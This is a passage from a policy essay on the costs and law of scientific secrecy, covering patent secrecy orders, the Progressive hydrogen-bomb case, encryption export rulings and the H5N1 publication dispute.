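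Dependence on the most cited 1 per cent of foreign papers did at least twice as much damage as dependence on the top 3 per cent. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half.

War disrupts science in many other ways, which is the study's obvious weakness. Iaria and his co-authors allowed for changes that affected a whole field on one side, such as all Allied chemistry. They used more than 6,500 obituaries to check whether scientists who relied on foreign research had died in greater numbers, and they repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. The result held after these checks.

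This finding does not carry over directly to secrecy law, because a secrecy order hides one invention, while the biochemists lost access to new work across their entire field for years. But secrecy laws target important results, as Gross's citation figures show, so the harm may be larger than the number of hidden results suggests. The Pentagon's 2026 limits on research partners look more like the boycott, because they separate scientists by country. Even so, an American physicist can read a Chinese paper the day it appears, so a loss as large as 30 per cent seems unlikely.

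Defenders of restriction can also cite this study. If losing the best foreign research cut American biochemists' output by almost a third, withholding American research might slow a rival just as much. But a secrecy law also keeps that research from most American scientists, so it is still unclear which country the law would slow more.

### Who leaves a field and who enters it

Gross also asked what happened to the firms that received secrecy orders. For each firm and field of technology, he calculated what share of the firm's wartime patent applications officials had ordered secret. He then compared the firm's patenting in that field before and after the war.

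The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in a firm's chance of filing any patent in the field during a five-year period. It compares a firm whose wartime applications were all secret with one where almost none were.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Firms without a wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |

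Most of the effect came from the firms with the highest shares of secret applications. Gross found no clear effect on firms with a wartime research contract or on firms with many earlier patents. Small firms with no government customer seem to have had the most to lose and the fewest other fields to turn to.

The figures count patents, and some firms may have continued inventing but kept the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms, which usually find that switch easier, changed the least. His inference is reasonable, but patent records cannot show whether it is correct.

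A firm had good reasons to give up. The letter announcing a secrecy order offered no way to appeal. National Cash Register stood to lose its patent rights in Britain unless it pursued an application there, which the American order forbade. Secrecy could also keep a product off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Other companies may have sold substitutes in the meantime, so it is unclear how much customers lost.

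Researchers who never enter a field are harder to count, because they leave no record in it. The best evidence comes from a case in which a barrier was removed. DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice, one that made them prone to cancer and another that let researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues. According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, the company imposed strict licences and demanded a share of the income from later discoveries, even from academics. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use the mice without paying royalties.

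*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers that had each introduced a new kind of mouse. The agreements opened access to about a tenth of these mice, and the rest served as a comparison. Citations to the papers on the newly opened mice rose significantly. Most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the paper before, and they worked on a wider range of subjects. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) also reported that scientists did not create fewer new mice after the agreements. This is evidence against the fear that openness removes the incentive to invent, at least among academics.

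Before the agreements, researchers lacked the mice or the freedom to use them. Secrecy was not the barrier, because anyone could already read the papers. The agreements also made the mice available from a large non-profit supplier, so some of the new interest may have come from the mice being easier to order.

The finding about DuPont's mice is still relevant to security clearances. A manager can clear the specialists who obviously need a secret result, just as DuPont could have licensed the laboratories already using its mice, but cannot list the people who would have found an unexpected use for that result.

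US controls on dangerous pathogens limit who can work with them but do not stop researchers from publishing what they find, so the growth in published research under these controls does not show that secrecy is harmless. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and, in 2002, a law on bioterrorism. The resulting regulations cover the possession, use and transfer of dangerous agents, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. The number of papers rose after 2002, and new authors kept joining the field.

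Money was a large part of the reason. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* noted that the Bush administration increased funding for this research while the laws added many procedural steps. Dias and her co-authors therefore also counted papers per million dollars of funding. They compared the two pathogens with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the new rules did not cover. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

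| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Researchers concluded that work on the regulated agents had become two to five times as expensive. But the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, for reasons unrelated to the rules. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would have risen by the same proportion anyway, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

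Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because a sudden increase in funding pays for buildings, equipment and training before it produces papers. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* also objects that the study did not consider what kind of research the money supported. The figures are consistent with the rules having substantially hindered research, but they cannot separate that effect from the effect of expanding a field very quickly. They do show that a government can draw people into a restricted field if it pays enough.

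### Errors that outsiders cannot catch

Counts of patents and papers are a poor guide to mistakes, since a wrong result can attract as many citations as a correct one. The number of readers might affect whether a mistake is noticed. Suppose a secret report contains an error and each reader has a 10 per cent chance of noticing it (an invented figure). The chance that nobody notices is 59 per cent (0.9⁵) with five cleared readers and about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰) with fifty readers.

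The calculation assumes that readers notice errors independently, which is rarely quite true. People who trained together and work in the same laboratory tend to overlook the same errors. Outsiders are therefore more valuable, because they are more likely to bring a different method or have an unpublished result that does not fit.

A secret programme can still correct itself if enough capable people work in it, as the German nuclear programme did when Hanle explained Bothe's graphite result within three months. The British navy did not correct the faults in its gunnery system this way. A government that needs secrecy can reduce the risk of uncorrected mistakes by paying a separate team to check the work, although the same officials usually choose both teams.

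### Advances made in secret

Defenders of restriction reply that some of the greatest technical advances of the century came from secret programmes. The atomic bomb is the obvious example. Wartime radar drew on published physics but made most of its progress in secret laboratories. They argue that these programmes should have failed if secrecy did as much damage as its critics claim.

Gross's findings partly support this reply. He found no detectable loss of citations for inventions by firms with wartime research contracts. The fields with the most secrecy orders, such as radar and cryptography, grew quickly before and after the war. Contractors could also ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, so the people most likely to use it could often learn about it. This fits Szilard's complaint, which was about barriers between insiders.

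Contractors also had public money and a guaranteed customer. Their success shows that a government can overcome the harm secrecy does to research by paying for the work, but not that the harm was small. Judging that would require comparing the same programme with and without secrecy. Gross is also cautious about the growing fields, because they were already growing before the orders and he had no clean comparison group for them.

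Public-key cryptography is a weaker example for defenders of secrecy. GCHQ developed it first, but the wider world benefited only after academics discovered the same ideas independently.

Gross also found good evidence that the wartime orders kept inventions out of public view. New technical words from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. This does not show that the inventions stayed out of foreign hands, since spying would not have made the words more common in those sources.

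Defenders of secrecy also argue that a narrow restriction does little harm, and for peacetime patents the figures largely support this. From 2005 to 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 secrecy orders and received 5.8 million applications, or about one order for every 5,000 applications. Even if each order had prevented ten later inventions, an invented figure that is probably too high, the loss would equal about 0.2 per cent of all applications. Many orders were also short. In the sample that de Rassenfosse and his co-authors matched, more than a third lasted less than two years, and even an ordinary patent took about 23 months to appear.

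At the wartime rate of one application in 25, the same assumption would imply a loss equal to 40 per cent of all applications. The true loss was surely much smaller, but the comparison shows how much the defenders' argument depends on keeping the category narrow.

Secrecy can also burden one field far more than the national average indicates. Between 1939 and 1945, officials made secret about 38 per cent of the radar applications that later became patents, 45 per cent of those in cryptography and 75 per cent of those in nuclear reactions. Gross had to leave the Manhattan Project's patents out of his main analysis because the government kept them secret after 1945. His estimates are therefore of little use for assessing secrecy in atomic energy, the field that American law restricts most.

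The range of inventions subject to secrecy orders could widen again. In 2012, after the House of Representatives had raised the idea, the Patent Office asked for comments on extending the orders to inventions that mattered to the economy. Industry groups objected that this would discourage research or drive it away from the patent system. In August 1945, when officials discussed whether to keep the wartime system in peacetime, several had similarly feared that it would push inventors underground and slow technical progress.

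## Can the law draw the line?

Narrow secrecy seems to do little harm to research, so it matters whether a statute can pick out dangerous results and leave the rest of science alone. Such a law is hard to write because Congress has to describe discoveries that nobody has made yet. A list of particular facts will miss new ones and may show a rival what to look for. General words such as "detrimental to the national security" leave officials to decide what the law covers. American courts have examined these laws only a few times, mostly in disputes over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb and over encryption software.

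### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. Courts have good reasons to distrust a prior restraint more than later punishment. Punishment follows a trial, usually before a jury that can look at what the defendant published. A judge who forbids publication has to predict the harm, and readers cannot check the prediction because they never see the article. A court can also usually punish a publisher for disobeying its order, even if a higher court later finds the order wrong.

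In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a newspaper for attacking local officials. But the Court added that in wartime a government might prevent publication of the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the Court to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court refused by six votes to three, though the justices in the majority gave different reasons. Justice Potter Stewart thought publication would have to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country before a court could block it. Some justices also stressed that Congress had passed no law authorising such an order.

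Congress had passed a law for atomic secrets, the Atomic Energy Act, which allows the government to seek a court order against anyone about to disclose Restricted Data. Before 1979, officials had prevented disclosures without going to court. In 1950, for instance, the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine stopped its presses, changed the text and burned 3,000 printed copies.

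### Howard Morland's article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned an article on secrecy in nuclear weapons production. The writer, Howard Morland, was an activist who had never worked on weapons. He read published material, toured weapons plants, interviewed people who knew the industry, and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He and the editors wanted to show that the secrecy protected little and kept citizens out of an important debate. The Department of Energy classified questions about plutonium production that a congressman had sent it on Morland's behalf.

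The department obtained a draft of the article early in 1979 and asked the magazine to remove the technical parts. The editors refused, and the government sued. On 9 March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, barred publication while he considered the case.

Government lawyers relied on the born-secret reading of the Act, under which it made no difference that Morland had never seen a secret document. Warren summarised their argument in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. They held that even information from public sources could become secret if someone "drew it together" in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Some of Manley's reviewers had said much the same about collecting harmless facts in a single volume. The point is reasonable, since choosing the right facts out of thousands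 takes skill, but it is hard to follow as a legal rule, because a writer can check that every source is public and still not know whether publishing the finished article is a crime.

Both sides submitted sworn statements from scientists. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, now supported the government. He stated that the design ideas in Morland's manuscript were not in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew them. The physicist Theodore Postol gave evidence for the magazine and used Bethe's published article as one of his sources. The defence argued that any diligent person could find the information, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

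Warren heard part of the case in secret. Morland and the editors refused to accept security clearances, because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances, so they could not tell their clients what they had heard. This left Morland in much the same position as the Pennsylvania book's writers, who never learned officially what was wrong with their chapter.

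### Judge Warren's decision

Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a full trial, in an opinion dated 28 March. He concluded that the article contained ideas that were vital to the hydrogen bomb and that he could not find in public sources. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would fail and build the weapon sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need large industries and skilled scientists. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the information was not as easy to find as the magazine claimed.

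Warren also compared Morland with G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph. He thought Taylor's example showed that a gifted person can find something in public material that everyone else has missed. But the example also supports the other side, because a government with the industry to build a hydrogen bomb probably employs several people as able as Taylor.

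Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and threatened mainly embarrassment if published. Here the government also had a specific statute, which he did not find too vague or too broad. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

His main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He concluded that publishing the article was comparable to publishing troop movements in wartime and so fell within the exception in *Near*.

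Warren compared how bad the two mistakes would be but said little about how likely they were. Several unlikely things would have to happen for a magazine article to lead to the end of humanity, including a foreign government spending years on a weapon and then using it. A judge who ignores those odds will have to grant an injunction whenever an official can describe a large enough disaster. In Warren's defence, the ruling was preliminary, and a judge who cannot yet tell who is right has some reason to avoid the irreversible mistake.

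The comparison with troop movements is weaker. A censor can let a newspaper print a ship's sailing date once the ship arrives, because the date is no longer dangerous. The principles of a weapon do not go out of date in this way, so an order to hide them could last for decades.

Warren knew that his decision rested on a technical dispute he was poorly placed to settle. He had rejected a proposal for a panel of experts to advise him because he thought it would only add to the opinions he already had. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that the parties settle out of court, so before issuing the order Warren offered them five mediators, but the magazine declined.

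### Why the government dropped the case

While the magazine was appealing, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found that the open shelves of the Los Alamos library held a more detailed government report. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the injunction. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons, set out his own account in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A small newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September 1979.

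The government abandoned the case the next day, saying that the information was now public. Its lawyers had argued the appeal four days earlier, and critics suspected that the government also feared a ruling against the born-secret rule. The timing fits both explanations. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October without deciding who was right.

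The restraint lasted about six months. It did not prevent publication, and the lawsuit drew far more attention to the article than a small magazine could have attracted alone. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs. No public evidence links either weapon to the article, though a government that had used it would have little reason to say so.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes the case as one of the few in American history in which a court issued an injunction to stop a story. Warren's opinion does not bind other judges, and no higher court has ruled on the born-secret rule since. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) called the government's power to classify privately generated nuclear information "constitutionally questionable" and noted that officials had last used it in 2001.

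### How a patent secrecy order works

The government had to persuade a judge to stop *The Progressive* from publishing, but it can stop an inventor from disclosing an invention without going to court. The Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order whenever the responsible agency objects to disclosure. If a government agency owns a share in the invention, that agency decides whether to request the order. Otherwise, the defence agencies that see the application decide.

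In its 1980 report, the House Committee on Government Operations wrote that the Patent Office "waits table for invention secrecy". The office could point out that somebody had already published an invention, but it could not refuse to issue a secrecy order. This seems to have changed little. A Patent Office official told Inventors Digest that he knew of no occasion when the office had failed to follow an agency's recommendation.

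The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. One applies to export-controlled technology and still lets the inventor apply for patents in certain countries. Another requires the inventor to treat classified data in the application like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers everything else, including requests from agencies outside the Defense Department.

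The defence agency can renew an order each year just by telling the Patent Office that the national interest still requires it. The inventor may ask to show the invention to someone or to have the order lifted, but the Patent Office passes the request to the agency, which decides. The office expects only about five requests a year to lift an order and twenty to change one or to allow a disclosure.

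An inventor who deliberately breaks an order can lose the patent, pay a fine of up to $10,000 and spend two years in prison. The order continues to cover the invention even if the inventor withdraws the application. The House committee noticed that the government took the opposite view when inventors asked for money. In those cases, defence agencies maintained that an invention had no recognisable value until the Patent Office had found it patentable.

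Once the Patent Office tells inventors that it would have granted the patent but for the secrecy order, they can claim compensation for the damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If they and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventors can sue for the rest.

Inventors have difficulty proving their loss. An inventor who has never been allowed to show a product to customers has no sales figures to show a court. When the government was the only potential buyer and chose not to buy the invention, agencies have argued that there was no loss. The largest settlements in the House report went to big companies and took many years. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus payments for future use, for a radar invention that had been secret from 1941 to 1945. General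 Electric received $400,000 in 1977 for another radar invention from the same years, and the government paid it a further $875,000 for a licence. In both cases, much of the claim was for government use of the invention rather than for the secrecy.

The rule for atomic weapons is stricter. Relyea, in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*, explains that the 1946 Act prohibited patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material. The Act also required inventors to report such discoveries to the Atomic Energy Commission, even if they did not seek a patent.

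### How many orders fall on private inventors

The most recent figures come from secondary sources. A video about patents, *Your patent sucks*, puts the number of orders in effect in fiscal year 2025 at 6,543, with 18 that year on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article that includes figures later than its date, gives the same total and reports that the government issued 102 new orders and lifted 30. These numbers fit the official count of 6,471 for the year before.

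The table adds the figures that the Federation of American Scientists reported for 2018 and the Patent Office's own figures for 2020 to 2024.

| Fiscal year | New orders | On private inventors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 85 | 43 | 51% |
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 48% |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 1% |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 18% |

The share has ranged from zero to half within a few years, and in 1991 it was about two-thirds. Inventors did not change what they invent that quickly, so the agencies may have changed how they apply or count the orders. Outsiders cannot tell because the government has not released its current criteria for choosing which inventions to review. The published counts also don't show how many of the 6,543 orders in force apply to private inventors.

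### Davida, Nicolai and the House report

In April 1978, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions by people who had no secret information. One order, requested by the NSA, covered George Davida's encryption device. The other covered the Phasorphone, an inexpensive scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle that would let ordinary people keep their telephone and radio conversations private.

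Nicolai went to the press, as Davida had. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Inman, then the NSA's director, later blamed the Davida order on a bureaucratic error.

The episode shows how much the general wording of the Invention Secrecy Act leaves to officials. The NSA had a real interest in cryptography, since devices that protect an American's telephone calls can also protect a foreign government's messages. But the Act did not require the agency to show that these devices would do so, or to weigh their benefit to people who wanted privacy. The agency withdrew both orders because of bad publicity, which does little to protect inventors who obey a secrecy order and keep quiet.

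The two cases helped prompt the House committee's investigation. In December 1980 the committee reported that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, or whether the Act was compatible with the First Amendment. Defence officials had delegated the power to request orders far down the ranks. The Patent Office was also making inventors protest to the agency before they could use their legal right to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, a requirement Congress had removed from the bill in 1951.

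The committee also compared the Act with the presidential order on classification, which set a stricter standard for classifying government documents than the Act set for keeping private inventions secret. Under the order, an official classifying a document had to believe that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The Act required only an agency head's opinion that disclosure of the invention "would be detrimental".

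The committee thought Congress should settle the questions it had postponed in 1951, when it extended wartime secrecy without explaining why secrecy was needed in peacetime. Congress has left the main parts of the system in place. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) found no sign that a private inventor had ever challenged a secrecy order in court under the First Amendment.

The next year a married couple, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued the government over their invention, a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The government had made it secret in 2009, and the couple had spent five years on appeals within the system. Their suit cited both their freedom of speech and their right to compensation. The government lifted the secrecy orders and paid them $63,000 before the case came to trial.

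### Encryption software as speech

The government also used export controls to restrict encryption. An encryption program is harder to classify than a magazine article, because a programmer can read it and a computer can run it. Programmers write source code, which people can understand, and another program converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine follows.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and discuss it with other mathematicians. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because it treated such software as a weapon. He sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with him by two votes to one.

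The majority treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint on scientific expression. Officials could refuse a licence on broad national security grounds, an applicant might wait indefinitely for an answer, and no court could properly review the decision. The government therefore lost regardless of whether it was right about the danger of encryption.

Camp's *Code as Speech* notes that the court cancelled the panel's opinion by deciding to rehear the case with a larger group of judges. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules and largely freed publicly available source code, so the larger group never ruled. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. The engineer Philip Karn brought a third challenge after the State Department let him export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. His case also went back to a lower court when the law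 changed.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, faced the same distinction. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely, but would need a licence for an electronic version that contained the programs. A foreign reader could type in the printed code, so the rule may have slowed a careless amateur but could hardly have delayed a foreign intelligence agency by more than a few days.

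In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. The American Civil Liberties Union called this the first such ruling by an appeals court. A correction on the mailing list Politech (2000) pointed out that *Bernstein* had come first, although that ruling had since been withdrawn.

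*Junger* protected programmers less than that announcement suggested. The judges held that what a program does still matters in deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it, but would not have to meet the very strict test for stopping a newspaper article. The judges accepted that national security could outweigh Junger's interest in publishing. They sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules, without deciding whether the old ones were constitutional.

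*Junger* still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. An appeals court in New York took a similar view of code in 2001, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected films. No appeals court decision now in force holds that a licence requirement for encryption code is an unlawful prior restraint. These cases are the main precedents for a dispute over controls on AI models, which are also software.

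### What a defensible law would need

A defender of restriction can accept most criticisms of these laws and still argue for a better one. Such a law would cover a narrow class of results that could soon cause severe harm, much as the Corson panel proposed. It would give officials a short time to convince a judge, and it would pay people for what they lost.

The Supreme Court set similar rules for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unlawful, and may hold the film back only briefly in the meantime. A secrecy law with the same rules would be much easier to defend than one that leaves the scientist to find a lawyer and sue.

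| Law | What it covers | When a court decides | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | All data in its field until officials release them | Before publication, if the government asks for an order | None for a suppressed article |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications in any field, if an agency objects | Usually only on claims for money | Available, but hard to obtain |
| Encryption export rules since 2000 | Certain software, with a broad exemption for published source code | Only if someone sues, and Congress has limited the grounds | None |

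None of these laws provides all the safeguards. The Atomic Energy Act provides the strongest court review, because officials have to persuade a judge before they can stop a publication, and Judge Warren ruled within three weeks. But the Act covers far more than dangerous information, and a scientist who publishes without asking could still face prosecution. The encryption rules have the narrowest scope, largely because the government gave up most of what it had tried to control. Only the Invention Secrecy Act offers compensation, but it has the weakest limits on what officials may keep secret.

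Compensation would also discourage careless secrecy orders, because the agency would have to pay for each one. It helps inventors who want to sell a product, but it would have done little for Morland or Bernstein, who wanted people to read their work.

Prompt review is useful only if the judge can assess the evidence. A court could appoint scientists with clearances to question both sides, though Warren declined to do so. But most of these scientists would have worked in the secret programme and might share its officials' view of what outsiders could discover. Judges can at least hold the hearing in private. In a 1958 case about an invention for evading radar, an appeals court ruled that an inventor could have a secret trial on compensation while the secrecy order was still in force.

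The law can more easily draw the line at ownership, as presidential orders on classification already do by leaving most private research alone. Scientists can understand that rule without a lawyer. But it does not cover a scientist who independently discovers something dangerous, the case the born-secret rule was meant to cover.

A law that covers such a person needs a clear test of danger, and courts have had few chances to supply one. The government dropped the suit in Morland's case, changed the rules in Bernstein's and settled with the Damnjanovics, each time before an appeals court could give a final answer. Alex Wellerstein thinks officials manage secrecy orders to avoid a precedent on the constitutional question. A more generous explanation is that officials gave way because they saw the restriction was no longer useful. Either way, the next inventor or writer has to decide whether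 to obey an order without knowing if it is lawful.

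## Dual-use biology after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The government said the attacker was most likely a microbiologist in the United States. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, these statements raised serious doubts about whether scientists could be trusted. In 2008 the FBI said the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory who had recently killed himself. Some scientists still question the evidence. If the FBI was right, restrictions on what journals could publish would not have stopped him, because he already had the bacteria and the skill.

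Before the 2001 attacks, the argument about secrecy had mostly concerned rival governments. Afterward, officials feared that a small group, or one person, might learn something useful for an attack from ordinary medical research. Scientists call such work dual-use research because its results can be used for good or harm. Both a vaccine developer and an attacker would need to know how a virus escapes the immune system, for example. Most of this research took place in universities and hospitals, where no law like the Atomic Energy Act applied, and the results appeared in open journals.

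### The Fink report

Some published results in biology were causing alarm. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. The next year a team in New York State announced that it had built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The National Academies asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, to recommend what to do about such research.

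*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Academies report, identified seven classes of experiment that should be reviewed before they began: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to treatment, make it more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon. The report proposed that local biosafety committees, about 400 of which already supervised genetic engineering, review the plans first and send difficult cases to a national committee.

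Fink's committee wanted the main review at this early stage because colleagues often learn of a result through conference talks and informal contacts long before it reaches a journal. It thought scientists and editors should handle publication without government regulation. A group of journal editors had already said in February 2003 that they would sometimes ask authors to change a paper, or reject it, if the likely harm outweighed the benefit.

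The committee also supported NSDD-189, President Reagan's directive that the government should classify fundamental research or leave it unrestricted. It opposed a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology because it thought the category would be vague and would do more damage by scaring scientists away from biodefence than the occasional publication of a dangerous result would. It warned that American rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted them. Szilard had faced the same problem with Joliot in 1939.

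On the committee's advice, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2004) gives it up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing. Fifteen federal agencies sent non-voting members. The board could advise the government and journals but could not give them orders. In 2005, the year of its first meeting, it supported the publication of work on the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. In 2011, it advised against publishing research in full for the first time.

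### Two bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of influenza mostly infects birds. By the end of 2011 doctors had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, and more than half of those patients had died, although mild cases probably escaped notice. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and virologists disagreed about whether it could ever do so easily.

Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced an altered H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a rough substitute for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both researchers.

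The American government asked the NSABB for advice. The board's 22 voting members spent five and a half weeks on the two papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the methods and data. Only selected scientists would have received the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant*.

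Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, give the board's two main reasons. Somebody might use the details in an attack. Publication might also lead more laboratories to work with the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely. The defenders of atomic secrecy had rarely used an argument like the second, which applies even if every reader is honest and careful.

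Supporters of publication thought the details would help laboratories that monitored infected poultry watch for changes like those the two teams had found, and help governments prepare vaccines sooner. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had funded the research, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, and that the knowledge was worth the risk. In a hostile commentary, *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments, and that virologists had never managed to predict a pandemic. The first objection is stronger, because the benefit to monitoring was plausible but hard to measure, and officials were trying to estimate it only after the viruses existed.

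Redaction also had a diplomatic drawback. Researchers depended on virus samples from countries with outbreaks, particularly Indonesia. Patexia's *Research on altered H5N1 virus uncensored* (2012) reports the World Health Organization's concern that these countries would be less willing to share samples if they could not see what foreign scientists learned from them.

It was also unclear who should receive the full papers. A list short enough to be safe would leave out many of the people who monitored outbreaks. If a thousand people received the details and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them (invented figures), the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 per cent. In any case, Fouchier had already revealed that the virus could become airborne among mammals, so it was too late to hide the main discovery, as it had been with the bomb after Hiroshima.

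### The board changes its mind

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this type of experiment to allow time for discussion. They later extended it to give governments more time to write rules, and it ended in January 2013. Like the pause before Asilomar, it stopped experiments but left researchers free to publish results they already had.

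In February, a meeting convened by the World Health Organization supported publishing both papers in full. At the end of March the American board, NSABB, reviewed revised versions. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision. The majority now thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it gave more weight to monitoring and international cooperation. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to share the full papers with only some scientists.

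Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. His complaint is a reason to doubt that the vote was a neutral finding that the papers were safe. But even if officials did steer the meeting, the lack of a system for limited sharing was a real obstacle.

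The government issued its first policy on dual-use research in the life sciences, which required agencies to review the projects they funded, a day before the board announced its new advice. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012) quotes the board's statement that this policy had informed its recommendations. Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* that NIH director Francis Collins accepted the new advice on 20 April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

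Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either paper since. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because biological attacks are very rare with or without such papers.

### An export licence for a scientific paper

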